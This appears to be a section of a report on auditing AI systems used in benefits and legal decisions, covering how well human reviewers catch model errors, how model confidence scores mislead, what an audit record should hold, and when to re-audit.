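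*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that fluent explanations can help people correct a model's wrong answers. The study gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with answers from ChatGPT-5, 40% of which were wrong. People who saw only the model's answer corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw its explanation corrected 47.5%, the best result of any group, though each group had only 20 people. The explanations showed no such benefit for visual puzzles.

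These results may differ because of what the reviewers could check. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can find the flaw in a bad explanation. The caseworkers couldn't look anything up because the researchers had asked them not to use outside tools.

Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review debt cases. Half the students used an assistant built on GPT-4.1, which linked each recommendation to quotations from the case file so that they could check it. These students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided students avoided. They were also about a quarter faster than the unaided students and 5.3 percentage points more accurate, averaged across requirements. The evidence on serious defects is thin, because only 11 of the reviewed cases had one that should have prevented judgment. The unaided group rejected eight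 of these and the assisted group nine. Both groups had up to ten minutes per case, much longer than court staff usually take.

Two experiments on fact-checking also favour showing reviewers the evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw the evidence a model had found but not its judgment did better where the model was right (79.3% compared with 61.5%) and no worse where it was wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that explanations built around extracts from the evidence did not increase people's reliance on wrong advice, compared with no explanation. A benefits office could therefore show caseworkers the rule and the relevant passages of the application, and reveal the model's verdict only after they have entered their own.

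Reviewers also need enough legal knowledge to use the evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. None wrote a consistent and logically sound judgment based on the right provisions, and the researchers warn that such texts can give non-experts a "false sense of legal correctness". Legal professionals also miss errors. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings that contained invented quotations, according to R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. Law Gazette (2026) reports that a database of court decisions involving AI-invented material had reached 1,598 cases by 9 June. Neither source shows how many errors reviewers caught beforehand.

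The largest experiment in courts doesn't answer that question either. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to receive an AI assistant and specific training, the assistant and general training, or no assistant. Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases, and appeals fell slightly. But parties might not appeal an error they haven't noticed. The specific training also led judges to ask fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify.

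An office shouldn't rely on a model's stated confidence to choose which cases people review. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, asked three consumer chatbots to decide 60 Indian contract disputes and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence score of 9 or more in 31.7% of the disputes, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%.

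Planners sometimes assume a rate of successful review without measuring it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of food assistance, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they review. In the invented audit, about 200 of the 390 wrongful approvals would remain if caseworkers corrected 47.5% of them, and about 320 would remain if they corrected 18.5%. Nobody has measured either rate on this task, so the office should measure its own caseworkers' rate by planting known errors.

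### What the audit file must hold

The file needs enough detail for someone to reconstruct a single decision years later. A record from the invented office might look like this:

```
application        10482, received 3 March 2026
model              exact version and settings
prompt             version 14, full text
supplied rule      full text, in force from 1 January 2026
retrieved texts    guidance note 12, full text as retrieved
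output             "eligible", with the full stated reasons
reviewer           approved after 9 seconds, opened no documents
```

If guidance note 12 turns out to be out of date, the office can find every decision for which the model received it. The last line matters because a signature alone doesn't show whether the caseworker checked anything.

The file should also link each legal claim in the output to the text that supports it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of someone asking how long they have to appeal a federal civil judgment against the US Department of Veterans Affairs. An answer of 30 days can cite a real rule and still mislead, because another part of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A reviewer can find this error only by knowing which provision the answer relied on.

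Alongside the individual decisions, the office should keep the test cases, the lawyers' verdicts, the pass marks and the date it set them, and every failed result. The supplier shouldn't see the test cases, since it could tune the system to pass them. Better Government Lab's *SNAP scenarios*, the public question set from the caseworker experiment, has 270 more questions that auditors can request if they suspect a model was trained on the public ones.

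### When to audit again

The office should repeat the whole audit for each new model version, because a new version can change any verdict. Providers may also change a model without announcing it, as seems to have happened with Claude Opus 4.6 between March and April 2026. The office should therefore run a fixed set of cases every week and investigate if the results change more than they normally do between repeated runs.

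When a law is amended, the auditor needs new test cases, ideally before the amendment takes effect. If the income limit rises to 2,200 euros, the auditor needs households with incomes just below, exactly at and just above both the old and the new limit. John and colleagues' study suggests that systems can make errors on amended law even when they handle other questions well. Ten of its 60 disputes concerned court orders to perform a contract, for which India changed the law in 2018. ChatGPT got seven of the ten right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five, although ChatGPT made no errors on the 20 disputes about forming a contract. Perplexity searches the web before it answers, so access to the current law didn't prevent its errors. Ten cases is a small sample, however, and some of the study's reference answers may be debatable because the Supreme Court had recalled its own ruling on whether the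 change covers older contracts.

Changes to the prompt or the collection of retrieved documents should also trigger the tests they could affect. So should a new group of applicants, or a successful appeal that reveals a type of case the auditor never tested. If caseworkers suddenly stop overruling the model, the office should find out whether the model has improved or the caseworkers have stopped checking its output.

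### Published audits

No published audit of a deployed legal or compliance system appears to combine tests of accuracy, wording, dependence on the rule and stated reasons. Magesh and colleagues tested commercial research tools that lawyers were already using, but only for false or unsupported answers. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) lists one audit of chatbots that answer questions about unemployment insurance and another of online calculators that estimate benefit eligibility.

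Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* comes closer to an audit of a system in use. It evaluates a benefits chatbot through a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot with caseworkers in Los Angeles, and reports that the chatbot improved their accuracy by an average of 40%. That is probably a relative gain, since accuracy in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment rose from 49% to 70%. The evaluation shows how much the chatbot helps caseworkers, but not whether its answers would change if California amended the eligibility rules.
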